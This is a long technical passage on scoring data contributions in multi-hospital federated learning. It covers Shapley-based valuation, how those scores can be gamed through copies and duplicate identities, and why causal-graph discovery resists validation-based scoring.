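KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The average surprise over all the datasets the model allows for equals the information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about θ.

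Suppose θ is a single number with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and each record equals θ plus noise with variance 100. The information gain from n records is ½ · log₂(1 + n/100) bits, so 100 records give 0.5 bits and 300 give 1 bit. The gain depends only on the number of records, while surprise also depends on what they contain. If 100 records leave the estimate of θ at 0, the surprise is 0.14 bits, but if they move it to 2, the surprise is 3.0 bits.

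A hospital with a badly calibrated instrument could therefore score higher than one that measured correctly. The score assumes that all parties share the right model and prior, and that their data come from that model. According to the paper, its method does not check whether submissions are truthful, and the paper suggests using legal contracts and trusted data-sharing platforms to address this.

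Unlike a validation set, the method lets parties accept a lower score in return for more privacy. They send only summary statistics, with as much random noise as they want, and more noise lowers the expected value of every coalition they join.

### Distance to the combined data

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Distribution Valuation*, build a reference from the parties' own data. They assume that the records of party i come from a mixture

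Pᵢ = (1 − εᵢ) · P* + εᵢ · Qᵢ

where P* is the population the parties care about, Qᵢ is any source of unsuitable records, and εᵢ is the share of records that come from it. A party's score is minus the distance between its records and a reference that contains equal numbers of records from every party.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It uses a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two records, for example 1 if they are identical and almost 0 if they are very different. The squared distance between two datasets is

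average similarity within the first + average similarity within the second − 2 · average similarity between them

Estimating the Wasserstein distance in LAVA takes far more data when records have many features, because its sampling error shrinks like m^(−1/d) for m records with d features. The sampling error of the MMD shrinks like m^(−1/2) regardless of d.

If the true population P* were available as the reference, a party's score would be −εᵢ · d(P*, Qᵢ), where d is the MMD. The combined data change this score by at most

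ε̄ · d(Q̄, P*)

where ε̄ is the average share of unsuitable records and Q̄ is the mixture of all of them. For example, suppose hospitals F, G and H get their unsuitable records from the same source, at a distance of 1 from the true population:

| Hospital | Unsuitable records | Score against the true population | Score against the combined data |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0% | 0 | −0.20 |
| G | 10% | −0.10 | −0.10 |
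| H | 50% | −0.50 | −0.30 |

On average 20% of the records are unsuitable, and no score is off by more than 0.20, so the bound holds. But G now ranks above F, whose data are perfect. If G and H each had 90% unsuitable records, the reference would be 60% unsuitable. F would score −0.60 and the other two −0.30 each. The reference mostly reflects the majority's data, so a lone hospital with good data can get the lowest score.

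Xu and colleagues also give a rule for deciding when one party's data are really better than another's. With 1,000 records per hospital, a kernel that never exceeds 1 and about 90% confidence, the gap between two scores must exceed

0.40 + 2 · ε̄ · d(Q̄, P*)

For F, G and H this is 0.80, much larger than any gap in the table, so the rule rightly gives no ranking. But applying the rule requires a value for ε̄ · d(Q̄, P*), which nobody can calculate without knowing the true population.

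The tests compared the scores with the performance of models trained on each party's data. On a mix of house prices from two regions, the correlation was 0.90 with a clean validation set as the reference and 0.77 with the combined data. On a pair of image datasets, it was 0.76 with the validation set and 0.56 with the combined data. Information gain had a correlation of −0.91 on the house prices, so it ranked the parties almost in reverse, and volume also did badly. The basic MMD score does not use labels, and a version that does needed the clean validation set.

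Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference*, drop the mixture assumption. They treat the score as a probability distribution over the parties:

P(s) ∝ p(s) · exp(T(s)/τ)

Here p(s) is the weight that party s has before anyone looks at its data, T(s) is a quick estimate of how well a model built from its data would do on the target task, and τ controls how strongly T(s) affects the score. The suggested value for M parties is τ = 1/log₂M. If three hospitals start with equal weights and have T values of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60, their scores are 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27.

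If T always ranks models by their true accuracy, the scores rank the parties correctly. Nguyen and Nguyen acknowledge that real estimates rarely rank models this well. Their method also calculates T on a validation set, so it does not help parties without one.

*Data Valuation in the Absence of a Reliable Validation Set* replaces the validation set with cross-validation, which uses parts of the training data in turn as test data. This method also relies on most of the data being correct, since mislabelled records used as test data affect which records look useful.

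### Agreement with the other parties

Peer prediction pays parties according to how well their reports match. The parties answer many questions, such as the diagnosis for each of 1,000 X-rays that nobody has labelled. Simply paying for matches would encourage everyone to answer "healthy" every time, so the payment subtracts the matches that would occur by chance:

payment = [same answer on a shared question] − [same answer on two different questions]

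Each bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. In the second bracket, the server compares one party's answer to one question with another party's answer to a different question.

Suppose half the patients are sick and each hospital's model is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two hospitals' answers then match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time on different questions, so each hospital scores 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per question on average. A hospital that always answers "sick" agrees with the other hospital half the time in both cases, so it averages a score of 0.

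*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (May 2026) uses this payment rule in place of an older one, Correlated Agreement, in which the server first estimates which pairs of answers occur together more often than chance and then pays for those pairs. Under the older rule, a hospital that swapped "sick" and "healthy" in every report earned the full reward while damaging the shared model, because its reports were still perfectly predictable. Under the new rule, a hospital earns −0.18 if it is the only one that swaps its answers.

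The new rule makes honesty the best strategy if matching answers occur together more often than chance and every other pair of answers occurs less often than chance. For two possible answers, this requires only that every party is right more than half the time and that the errors are independent. But if all parties swap their answers, they earn as much as if all were honest, so the proof also requires an honest majority. For two equally common answers with the same error rate, the paper proves that the rule withstands any share of dishonest parties below 50%.

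If two of five hospitals swap their answers, the honest ones earn 0 on average and the other two earn −0.09. If three swap, the honest ones earn −0.09 and the other three earn 0.

Independent errors are a strong assumption for hospitals. If A and B train the same model on the same records, they always agree, even when both are wrong. Each then scores 0.50 from the other and 0.18 from C, an average of 0.34. C scores 0.18, although it is the only one with different data.

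Another version of this method doesn't need a shared set of X-rays. Each parameter of the model is a question, and a party's answer is whether its update raises or lowers that parameter. The paper tested this on language models that several parties adapted to general text, finance, medicine and computer code. Parties that contributed nothing earned about zero, and those that reversed their updates earned large negative amounts. When five parties used it on 672 images of circuit boards, one party with poor data earned less than the rest. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of parties if each is compared with a fixed number of others.

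### Padding a dataset with copies

A party can copy records within its own dataset to make it look larger.

 

Copying every record once doubles the volume of a dataset with two features and multiplies the volume by 32 for a dataset with ten. In the information-gain example, a hospital that enters its 100 records three times scores 1 bit instead of 0.5.

To limit this, Xu and colleagues, who proposed the volume score, divide the space of possible records into small cubes and replace all the records in a cube with their average. They then multiply the volume of these averages by a factor for each occupied cube:

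1 + α + α² + … + α^φ

where φ is the number of records in the cube and α is a small number. With α = 0.05, the records (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a robust volume of 1.10, and unlimited copies raise it only to 1.11.

However, the score loses information about how common each kind of patient is. At α = 0, a cube with 500 patients counts the same as a cube with one. If α is too small or the cubes are too wide, an honest hospital with many similar patients loses value, although wider cubes catch more copies that a party has disguised with a little noise. Invented records can still raise the volume, because an invented patient far from all the others occupies a new cube.

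LAVA, the distance score that needs a validation set, resists padding with copies without such a correction. When Just and colleagues repeated a dataset up to five times, the distance stayed the same. Copying only the best record many times makes the dataset unbalanced and increases the distance.

### One hospital under two names

None of this helps if a party enters the same records under two names. In the three-hospital example, copies add nothing to a coalition's utility, but the copier's total score still rises. Suppose A registers a second time as A₂, so that three participants hold the same records and C holds different ones. C adds 0.10 in the quarter of orders where it joins first and 0.16 in the rest, so it scores 0.145. The other three share the remaining 0.215 equally and score 0.072 each.

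| Rule | A, before → after | B, before → after | C, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.110 → 0.143 | 0.110 → 0.072 | 0.140 → 0.145 |
| Banzhaf | 0.115 → 0.115 | 0.115 → 0.058 | 0.145 → 0.153 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0.160 → 0.160 |

Of the buyer's €36,000, A's share under the Shapley value rises from €11,000 to about €14,300, and B's falls from €11,000 to about €7,200. As A adds more names, its total approaches 0.20 and B's approaches zero. In the simplest case, given in *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), two sellers with the same data get half each, but if one of them also enters a copy, that seller gets two thirds and the other gets one third.

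Han, Wooldridge and colleagues explain this gain in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (2020). When a party enters the same data under a second name, its total score puts more weight on what the data adds to small coalitions. With three parties, the weights for joining first, second and last change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A adds 0.20, 0.13 and 0 on average in these positions, so its total becomes 0.20/2 + 0.13/3 = 0.143.

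They prove that registering under a second name never lowers a party's total Shapley value if no party's contribution grows as the coalition gets larger. C does not meet this condition, because it adds 0.10 alone and 0.16 when it joins the others. If C registered twice, its total would fall from 0.140 to 0.130.

Under the Banzhaf rule, a second name leaves A's total unchanged, and a third lowers it to 0.086. But B's score still halves. If the hospitals rescale the scores to divide the €36,000, A's payment rises from about €11,000 to €12,700, so the protection holds only for the raw scores. Leave-one-out removes the incentive completely, but it pays nothing to A or B even when both are honest.

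These drawbacks are hard to avoid. A, A₂ and B hold identical records, so any rule that satisfies symmetry must give them equal scores, and A's two names together get twice B's score. To keep A's total at 0.110, the rule would have to cut B to 0.055. Efficiency would then require C to get 0.195, more than it adds to any coalition. A network must give up one of these conditions or find out who is behind each name.

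*Rethinking Data Value* and *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) drop the symmetry requirement. In the second paper's experiments, the people who created a dataset kept all of its value no matter how many times a data packager copied it, and the packager received only the gain in performance that its copies produced. But a hospital that independently gathered the same records and registered later would also get nothing.

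*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) changes the utility function to guard against copied data. In an experiment, one party held images of the digits 0 and 8, and another held images of 2 and 8 and entered up to four copies of its data. With accuracy as the utility, the copier's total Shapley value rose with each copy and the honest party's fell. With the new utility function, the two parties' totals stayed equal, but they were no longer shares of the model's accuracy.

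When scores use the combined data as a reference, a party that registers twice also changes the reference. If hospital H from the earlier table registers twice, the average share of unsuitable records rises from 20% to 27.5%. F's score falls to −0.275 and H's rises to −0.225, so H, which has the worst data, now scores higher than F, which has the best. Under Nguyen and Nguyen's formula, the best of the three hospitals could raise its total score from 0.38 to 0.56 by registering twice.

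A party can also split its records and submit them under several names, without copying any. Pejo cites work showing that Shapley payments can encourage such splitting and that it makes the shared model worse.

### Cheating while the server computes the scores

Computing Shapley values by retraining gives the parties in federated learning another chance to cheat, because the server asks them to train models for many coalitions but cannot see which records they use. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that score blocks of records separately and add up each party's block scores.

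A party's total is then a weighted sum of the coalitions' utilities. It rises when coalitions with positive weights do better or those with negative weights do worse. Suppose A holds two blocks and C holds one. Each of A's blocks has a utility of 0.12 alone and 0.26 with C's block. A's two blocks together have 0.20, C's block alone has 0.10, and all three have 0.36. With honest retraining, A's total is 0.227 and C's is 0.133.

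A could secretly use both its blocks whenever the server asks for one alone, and supply useless data whenever the server asks for one block together with C's data. If this raises the first utility from 0.12 to 0.20 and lowers the second from 0.26 to 0.10, A scores 0.307 and C scores 0.053. The shared model is unaffected, because the parties had already trained it on their real data.

Zheng and colleagues ran the attack 90 times with three parties and 11 or 12 blocks. The attacker's Shapley value rose by 139% when the parties held different records with the same features, by 106% when they held different features, and by 210% when both differed. The other parties' combined score fell by 70%, 53% and 106%, with the last drop taking it below zero. Leave-one-out scores rose more than 500-fold in the first setting, partly because they started close to zero. The Beta(4,1) rule, which favours small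 coalitions, was much harder to exploit. The attacker gained 16% in the first setting and nothing in the other two.

Their remedy, Truth-Shapley, has two steps:

1. Treat each party's full dataset as one player and compute the ordinary Shapley value.
2. Divide each party's score among its blocks with a second Shapley calculation, in which a set of blocks is worth the score the party would get if it held only those blocks.

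In the example, A scores (0.20 + 0.26)/2 = 0.23 and C scores 0.13. A's score now depends only on coalitions in which each member uses its full dataset, and it never gives negative weight to a coalition that includes A. A therefore wants the models trained by those coalitions to be as good as possible. Zheng and colleagues prove that honest training gives a party its highest expected score, provided the party believes its full dataset produces the best model it can supply. In their experiments, the attacker gained nothing.

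Truth-Shapley is the only rule that meets efficiency, additivity, and separate symmetry and null-player conditions for parties and for the blocks within a party. It does not guarantee symmetry between blocks that belong to different parties.

In the three-hospital example, Truth-Shapley gives each hospital its Shapley value, so it does not address hospitals using second names. The assumption about the full dataset can also fail. If A had extra public data that it did not use for the shared model, it could add them when training alone. Raising its own utility from 0.20 to 0.30 would lift its score from 0.23 to 0.28.

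### When honest data earn the highest expected score

Zheng and colleagues assume that the data behind the shared model are genuine. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, ask how to make parties submit genuine data in the first place. They argue that a score must depend on something the parties do not know, since a party that knows exactly how the server will judge its data can tailor the data to fit. In their main scheme, a trusted coordinator holds a secret validation set T*, and the utility of a coalition's data D is

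v(D) = log p(T* | D) − log p(T*)

This is how much more probable the validation data become once the model has learned from D. Because of the logarithm, a party expects the highest utility when it submits its data honestly. For example, suppose a hospital initially considered all disease rates equally likely and has since seen two patients, both sick. It now gives the next patient a 3/4 probability of being sick. If it submits its records honestly, its expected utility for one validation patient is 0.131. If it submits three copies of each record, the model puts the probability at 7/8, and the expected utility falls to 0.073, because the overconfident prediction scores worse if the patient is healthy. Accuracy would not penalise the copies, since both models predict "sick".

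A Shapley value adds up many such utilities, and a party can influence only those of coalitions it belongs to. These all have positive weights, and honest data maximise the expected value of each one. Sim and colleagues prove that this holds for every semivalue under three conditions:

- All parties agree on the Bayesian model, the prior and how each dataset relates to the parameters.
- The validation set really comes from that model.
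- Each party believes that the others' submissions come from the model too, which in practice means that it expects them to be honest.

Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, where honesty means submitting data that lead to the same conclusions about the parameters as the party's real data. The result does not cover ordinary neural networks and assumes that no party registers under several names.

Sim and colleagues ran experiments with three parties in which one party submitted half its data, added wrong labels, tripled its dataset, invented mislabelled records outside the range of the real ones, or added noise to the features. Its average Shapley value was highest when it submitted its data unaltered, on all the datasets, which included 990 heart-disease records. But when the researchers added enough noise to the validation outcomes, submitting half the data or mislabelled data could score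 higher, because a less confident model fits noisy outcomes better.

Truthfulness and fairness conflict in three places. One is the choice of how much weight to give each coalition size. If the server scores each party's data alone, honesty is the best strategy whatever the others submit, but the score ignores overlap between the parties' data. Fairness requires some weight on every coalition size, and then honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if the others are honest. Putting more weight on small coalitions makes a party's score depend less on the others' lies, but also makes it somewhat less fair.

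A fixed budget causes another conflict. To share out €36,000 in proportion to the scores, the server divides each score by a total that the party's own data affect, and the proof no longer works. The server can fix the divisor in advance, but then the payments may exceed the budget. If it caps them, a party whose honest score is near the cap may lose nothing by cheating. In one experiment with a cap of 0.06, a party that tripled its dataset could earn the same maximum as an honest one.

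The third conflict arises when there is no validation set. Sim and colleagues hold back part of each party's data and use it to test the other parties. They can't test a party on its own held-back data, because it could choose the rest of its data to do well on that test. But this means no two parties face the same set of tests, so two parties that contribute equally to every coalition can receive different scores.

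## Why a causal graph cannot be scored like a predictor

Scores designed for predictors assume one or more of three things: held-out records can show which result is better, a result improves smoothly as records accumulate, and one record is roughly as good as another. Even when the parties want a predictor, copied records and rare patients weaken the last two assumptions. All three can fail when the parties want a causal graph.

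### Two models with identical predictions

Suppose several hospitals have measured the level of a protein in the blood, X, and the severity of a disease, Y. Both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Two causal models fit these data:

- The protein affects the disease: Y = 0.8X + noise
- The disease affects the protein: X = 0.8Y + noise

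The noise is Gaussian with a variance of 0.36 in both models. Whichever model is true, the best prediction of a patient's Y is 0.8X, with a mean squared error of 0.36. Every record has the same probability under both models, so no measure of fit can distinguish them on a validation set of any size. But a drug that raises X by one unit raises Y by 0.8 if the protein affects the disease, and does not change Y if the disease affects the protein.

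The same problem affects larger graphs. *Data-Driven Learning of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Gaussian Linear Structural Equation Models* (Zhang, Chen and Moustaki, 2026) gives an example with three variables. The correlation is 0.6 between X and Y, 0.5 between Y and Z, and 0.3 between X and Z. Because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, X and Z are independent conditional on Y, which means that among patients with the same Y, knowing X does not help to predict Z.

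Three graphs imply this pattern: the chain X → Y → Z, the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z, and the fork X ← Y → Z, where Y causes both X and Z. In a fourth graph, X → Y ← Z, Y is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. This graph implies the opposite pattern, with X and Z independent overall but related among patients with the same Y. For example, if two unrelated infections both cause fever, a feverish patient who does not have one is more likely to have the other.

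| Graph | Correlation of X and Z | Change in Z if X rises by 1 | Change in X if Y rises by 1 | Change in Z if Y rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X ← Y ← Z | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| X ← Y → Z | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| X → Y ← Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are Markov equivalent. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) summarises a simple test for this, which Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl gave in 1990. Two graphs are equivalent if and only if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not connected.

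A CPDAG, short for completed partially directed acyclic graph, represents a class of equivalent graphs. It shows an arrow where every graph in the class has the same arrow, and a plain line where the direction differs between graphs. The chain, the reversed chain and the fork share the CPDAG X — Y — Z, while the collider is the only graph in its class, so its CPDAG keeps both arrows. With Gaussian data and linear effects, the CPDAG is the most one can learn from observational data alone.

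The records may reveal very little about the direction of the arrows. In the earlier stroke example, age, the drug and stroke are all connected to each other, so there can be no collider whose two causes are unconnected. The six ways of drawing the arrows without a loop are therefore equivalent, and the CPDAG has three undirected edges. The hospitals can still work out the directions, because a drug cannot change a patient's age and the prescription came before the stroke. But this knowledge does not come from any party's records, so no score based on those records can credit a party for it.

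Held-out records can still rule out some graphs. If X and Z have a correlation of 0.3 in the validation set, the collider graph fits badly, and the parties can reject it. However, a graph that connects every pair of variables can reproduce any set of correlations, so measures of fit barely penalise unnecessary arrows.

Held-out experiments can distinguish the two models. If doctors randomly assign 50 patients to have X set to 1 and another 50 to have it set to 0, the two groups' average Y will differ by about 0.8 or about 0, depending on which model is true. The standard error of this difference is at most 0.2, so 50 patients per group would usually be enough. Brouillard, Squires and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* that predicting the outcome of an unseen experiment is the test closest to what users of causal graphs care about. They reviewed 167 papers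 from machine-learning conferences and found that only 7.5% of the evaluations on real data used such a test. Even when the real data included experiments, 89% of the studies did not use them for this test.

### From records to a graph

Causal discovery means working out a causal graph from data. Most methods need four assumptions:

- **Causal Markov condition:** once we know a variable's direct causes, the only other variables that tell us anything more about it are its effects.
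- **Faithfulness:** the data contain no independences except those that the graph implies.
- **No hidden common causes:** the records include every variable that affects two or more of the others.
- **No feedback:** no variable affects itself through a loop of causes.

Faithfulness can fail when two effects cancel. Suppose exercise directly reduces weight but also increases appetite, which raises weight. If the two effects were exactly equal in size, exercise and weight would be uncorrelated even though exercise affects weight. The assumption about hidden causes fails if a hospital in the stroke example does not record age. More records without age would then only make the misleading association look more certain.

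Tench and Demeester (2026) note in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery* that users often cannot check such assumptions. Brouillard and colleagues conclude that real problems violate most of them.

The best-known method is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang (2012), in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, describe it as follows:

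1. Connect every pair of variables with a line.
2. Test whether each connected pair is independent, first on its own, then among records with the same value of one neighbouring variable, then of two, and so on. As soon as a test finds independence, delete the line and note which variables the test held constant.
3. Look for cases where A and C each have a line to B but not to each other. If the test that separated A from C did not hold B constant, B must be a collider, so draw A → B ← C.
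4. Add any further arrows that follow from these, for example because the opposite direction would create a loop.

If the four assumptions hold and every test gives the right answer, the output is the correct CPDAG.

### When one more hospital makes an edge appear

With real data, the tests can be wrong. For Gaussian variables, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, use the statistic

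√(n − k − 3) · |½ · ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))|

where n is the number of records, k is the number of variables the test holds constant, and r is the correlation that remains when they are held constant. At the 1% significance level, the algorithm keeps the line only if the statistic is above 2.58.

Suppose the true correlation between two variables is 0.05. A hospital with 1,500 records can expect a statistic of about 1.9, too low to keep the line. Two such hospitals together can expect about 2.7, which is enough. The actual statistic varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 1, so the chance of finding the connection rises as follows:

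| Hospitals | Records | Expected statistic | Chance of finding the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,500 | 1.94 | 26% |
| Two | 3,000 | 2.74 | 57% |
| Three | 4,500 | 3.36 | 78% |

The second hospital adds more than the first did. This cannot happen on the accuracy curve that Karimireddy and colleagues assume, where each new record adds less than the one before. The chance of finding the line rises smoothly, but the hospitals have only one dataset, and the line is either found in it or not.

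Let the utility be 1 if a coalition finds the connection and 0 if it does not. In the typical case, neither hospital finds it alone but both together do, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. But if A happens to find it alone, B does not, and the two together do, A's value is 1 and B's is 0. A would then receive all of a €36,000 payment, although both hospitals hold equally many records from the same population. Leaving the connection out of a predictor would barely change its predictions, because a correlation of 0.05 explains only 0.25% of the variation in the outcome.

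Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, show what becomes possible when utility does change smoothly. They consider a fixed dataset i that joins more and more others drawn from a common population. As the number of parties I grows, its Shapley value approaches

(nᵢ/n̄) · cᵢ · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / I

where nᵢ is the number of records in the dataset, n̄ is the average number in the others, and cᵢ measures how much utility changes when the overall mix of records shifts slightly towards that dataset. This replaces an average over an enormous number of coalitions with three quantities.

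In that model, utility depends only on the mix of records, not on their number, so two hospitals with the same mix would achieve no more together than alone. In the example above, however, the correlation stays at 0.05 and the connection appears only because the number of records doubles. A small shift in the mix can also move a statistic across the 2.58 threshold and change the graph abruptly.

### How one missing line misdirects the others

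Suppose the weak correlation of 0.05 is the one between exercise and weight. The true model, with every variable scaled to a variance of 1, is

- appetite = 0.5 · exercise + noise
- weight = 0.5 · appetite − 0.2 · exercise + noise

Exercise then has a correlation of 0.5 with appetite, and appetite has a correlation of 0.4 with weight. The effect of exercise through appetite, +0.25, almost cancels its direct effect, −0.2.

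A hospital with 1,500 records easily finds the two strong correlations but will probably miss the weak one. The PC algorithm then deletes the line between exercise and weight. Because the test that led to this deletion did not hold appetite constant, step 3 makes appetite a collider (exercise → appetite ← weight). According to this graph, a drug that suppresses appetite would have no effect on weight. In fact, lowering appetite by one unit lowers weight by 0.5.

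The hospital's own records contain evidence against this. Among patients with the same appetite, the correlation between exercise and weight is −0.19, which gives a test statistic of about 7.4. The algorithm never runs this test because it has already deleted the line between exercise and weight.

Two hospitals together are more likely to keep the edge. Every pair of the three variables is then connected, and the CPDAG has no arrows. This graph is correct, although it is less definite than the single hospital's wrong one. A utility function that rewarded coalitions for the number of arrows they found would give the single hospital a higher score.

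Ramsey and colleagues propose a more cautious version of the algorithm, which repeats the tests for each such trio of variables and draws no collider if the results conflict. This helps with a chain A → B → C whose correlations are 0.25 and 0.2, which gives A and C a correlation of only 0.05. With 1,500 records, A and C seem independent whether or not B is held constant, so the cautious version does not assign directions. In simulations, it drew significantly fewer false arrowheads. But it makes the same mistake as the original in the exercise example, because exercise and weight seem independent only when appetite is not held constant.

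The result can also depend on the order in which the variables appear in the table. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (2012) shows that a wrong test can remove a variable from the list of neighbours, so that the algorithm skips a later test it would have run if the variables had been ordered differently. The same records can therefore give two different graphs, but the Shapley formula needs a single utility for each coalition. With the paper's revised algorithm, the order of the variables no longer affects which lines remain, but the tests can still be wrong.

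Kalisch and Bühlmann prove that the chance of finding the right lines approaches 100% as records accumulate, provided the data are Gaussian and faithful, each variable has few neighbours, and the correlations that matter are not too close to zero. Filter and colleagues acknowledge that noise in early batches can still make the graph worse for a while.

Scores averaged over many graphs look more orderly. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on 100 simulated graphs with 30 variables each and measured each method's F1 score, this time for finding the real arrows. The score of the best method, FoundCause, rose from 0.43 with 100 records to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000. Some methods got worse with more records, such as CauScale, whose score peaked at 0.41 and then fell to 0.35 with 10,000. A network could not use such an average curve to tell whether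 a particular hospital's records had improved the network's own graph.

### When 25 records are worth as much as 100,000

Observational records show what happened when doctors and patients made their usual choices, while experimental records show what happened after someone deliberately set a variable. In the protein example, a million observational records cannot show the direction of the effect, but the trial with 100 patients usually can.

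A trial that reveals nothing by itself can still be valuable when combined with other data. Suppose hospital A has 100,000 observational records, and hospital C has used a drug to hold a protein at its average level in 25 patients. C's records alone cannot show whether the protein affects the disease, because its level is the same in every patient. A's records show that the disease score normally has a standard deviation of 1. If the protein affects the disease, holding it constant reduces the standard deviation to 0.6. If the disease affects the protein, the standard deviation stays at 1. When the protein does affect the disease, C's 25 patients typically raise the odds in favour of that model from even to about 100 to 1.

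If finding the direction has a utility of 1, A and C each have a Shapley value of 0.5 and receive €18,000 of the €36,000. Dividing the money by record count would give C €9.

*The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (2026) analyses combinations of experimental and observational records for linear Gaussian models. When one variable affects the other, the mix of records determines how fast the evidence for the right graph grows. Because this growth is exponential, a small change in the mix can make a large difference. The paper finds that observational records remain important even after someone has experimented on the cause, if the experiments change the cause only slightly and the noise is moderate, because observational records show how much the outcome normally varies.

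Experiments also differ in value, depending on which questions the other parties' data have left open. Suppose the parties know that the graph is X — Y — Z. An experiment on Y settles both directions, because it shows whether X, Z or both respond. An experiment on X settles both only if Y responds, because the graph must then be X → Y → Z. If Y does not respond, the reversed chain and the fork both remain possible. In the collider graph, both directions are already known, so neither experiment adds anything about them.

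Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, work out how many experiments are needed to find all the causal directions among N variables. If each experiment randomises only one variable, N − 1 are enough. If each can randomise many, log₂(N) + 1 are enough and, in the worst case, necessary. For 16 variables, that is five experiments instead of 15. The result assumes no hidden common causes, feedback loops or selection bias, and it ignores errors due to small samples.

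### Finding the direction without an experiment

Observational data can reveal the direction if the parties accept stronger assumptions. One approach relies on noise that is not Gaussian. Suppose X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the noise is too, and Y = X + noise. There are four equally likely cases:

| X | Noise | Y | X − 0.5Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
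| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The reversed model predicts X as 0.5Y, and the last column shows the remaining error. This error is always zero when Y is 2 or −2 and never zero when Y is 0, so it depends on Y. That violates the reversed model, which requires the noise to be independent of the cause, Y. In the true direction, the noise has the same distribution whatever X is. With Gaussian data, the noise looks independent of the cause in both directions, which is why the two protein models are indistinguishable.

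*Bayesian Discovery of Linear Acyclic Causal Models* (2012) reports that with enough non-Gaussian data, such methods can find the whole graph rather than only its equivalence class. Some nonlinear models also make the causal direction identifiable. In these cases, a validation set could help to score a causal graph if the parties measure fit in a suitable way. According to *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes* (2025), scoring linear models as if the noise were Gaussian identifies only the equivalence class, even when the noise is not Gaussian.

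But the direction is then only as reliable as the assumption about the noise. In Li and colleagues' tests, LiNGAM, a method for linear effects with non-Gaussian noise, had F1 scores of 0.21, 0.20 and 0.24 on three kinds of simulated data. A control that ordered the variables at random had 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20. Much of the simulated data broke LiNGAM's assumptions, and hospital data may too.

Tench and Demeester combine the graphs from several algorithms and ask an expert, either a person or a language model, when the algorithms disagree about a line or its direction. This method beat most of the individual algorithms on most measures, but the expert in their experiments was a simulation that knew the true graph and answered a fixed share of questions correctly. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) argues that language models have probably memorised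 the standard benchmark graphs, which can make them look better than they are on familiar examples. When an expert supplies the direction, the parties must also decide whether any of them should be paid for it.

### How few real graphs are known

Some benchmarks have a known graph. Researchers can simulate data from a graph they have chosen, or from published networks such as Asia, which has eight variables related to lung disease. They can also build a physical system they fully understand. The Causal Chambers, for example, are devices with sensors and adjustable settings. *FoundCause* (2026), which introduced the method of that name, uses the light-tunnel version, whose graph follows from known physics. With such data, researchers can test whether a scoring scheme rewards the right parties, but a hospital network still has no known graph for its own question.

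Real datasets with an accepted graph are rare. Of the 167 papers reviewed by Brouillard and colleagues, 62% used real data, but in more than a third of those (37 papers), the only real dataset was one that Karen Sachs and co-authors published in 2005. It records 11 proteins and other signalling molecules in thousands of human immune cells under several experimental conditions. Sachs also co-wrote the review, which warns that the dataset's reference graph is not definitive and varies between studies.

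*Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses a version with 17 arrows and calls it a "ground-truth proxy". *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2025) uses one with 20. Both versions leave out the feedback loops found in cells. For example, the molecule PIP3 activates the protein Akt, which in turn inhibits PIP3, but a graph without loops can include only one of these effects. The best results on this dataset have stalled at about 12 missing, extra or reversed arrows.

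Li and colleagues collected 13 real datasets with published graphs, but caution that nobody has independently confirmed that the graphs are correct. Methods ranked differently on these datasets than on simulated data. FoundCause, the best method on simulated data, had an F1 score of 0.62 on one kind of simulated data but 0.21 on the real datasets, where the best method without experimental records reached 0.39. A method's performance on simulations is therefore weak evidence that it will find the right graph for a network of hospitals.

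### The axioms without a utility function

Shapley's theorem still holds here, since it applies to any rule that assigns a number to each coalition, but the right numbers are hard to find. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* lists its reliance on a known task, algorithm and performance measure as an outstanding limitation. When the parties want a causal graph, they lack the performance measure, because computing it requires the true graph.

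Suppose hospital A's data lead to the answer that X causes Y, hospital B's data lead to the opposite answer, and their combined data agree with A's. The utility is 1 if a coalition gets the direction right and 0 if it does not:

| | If X causes Y | If Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Utility of B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Utility of A and B | 1 | 0 |
| A's Shapley value | 1 | −0.5 |
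| B's Shapley value | 0 | 0.5 |

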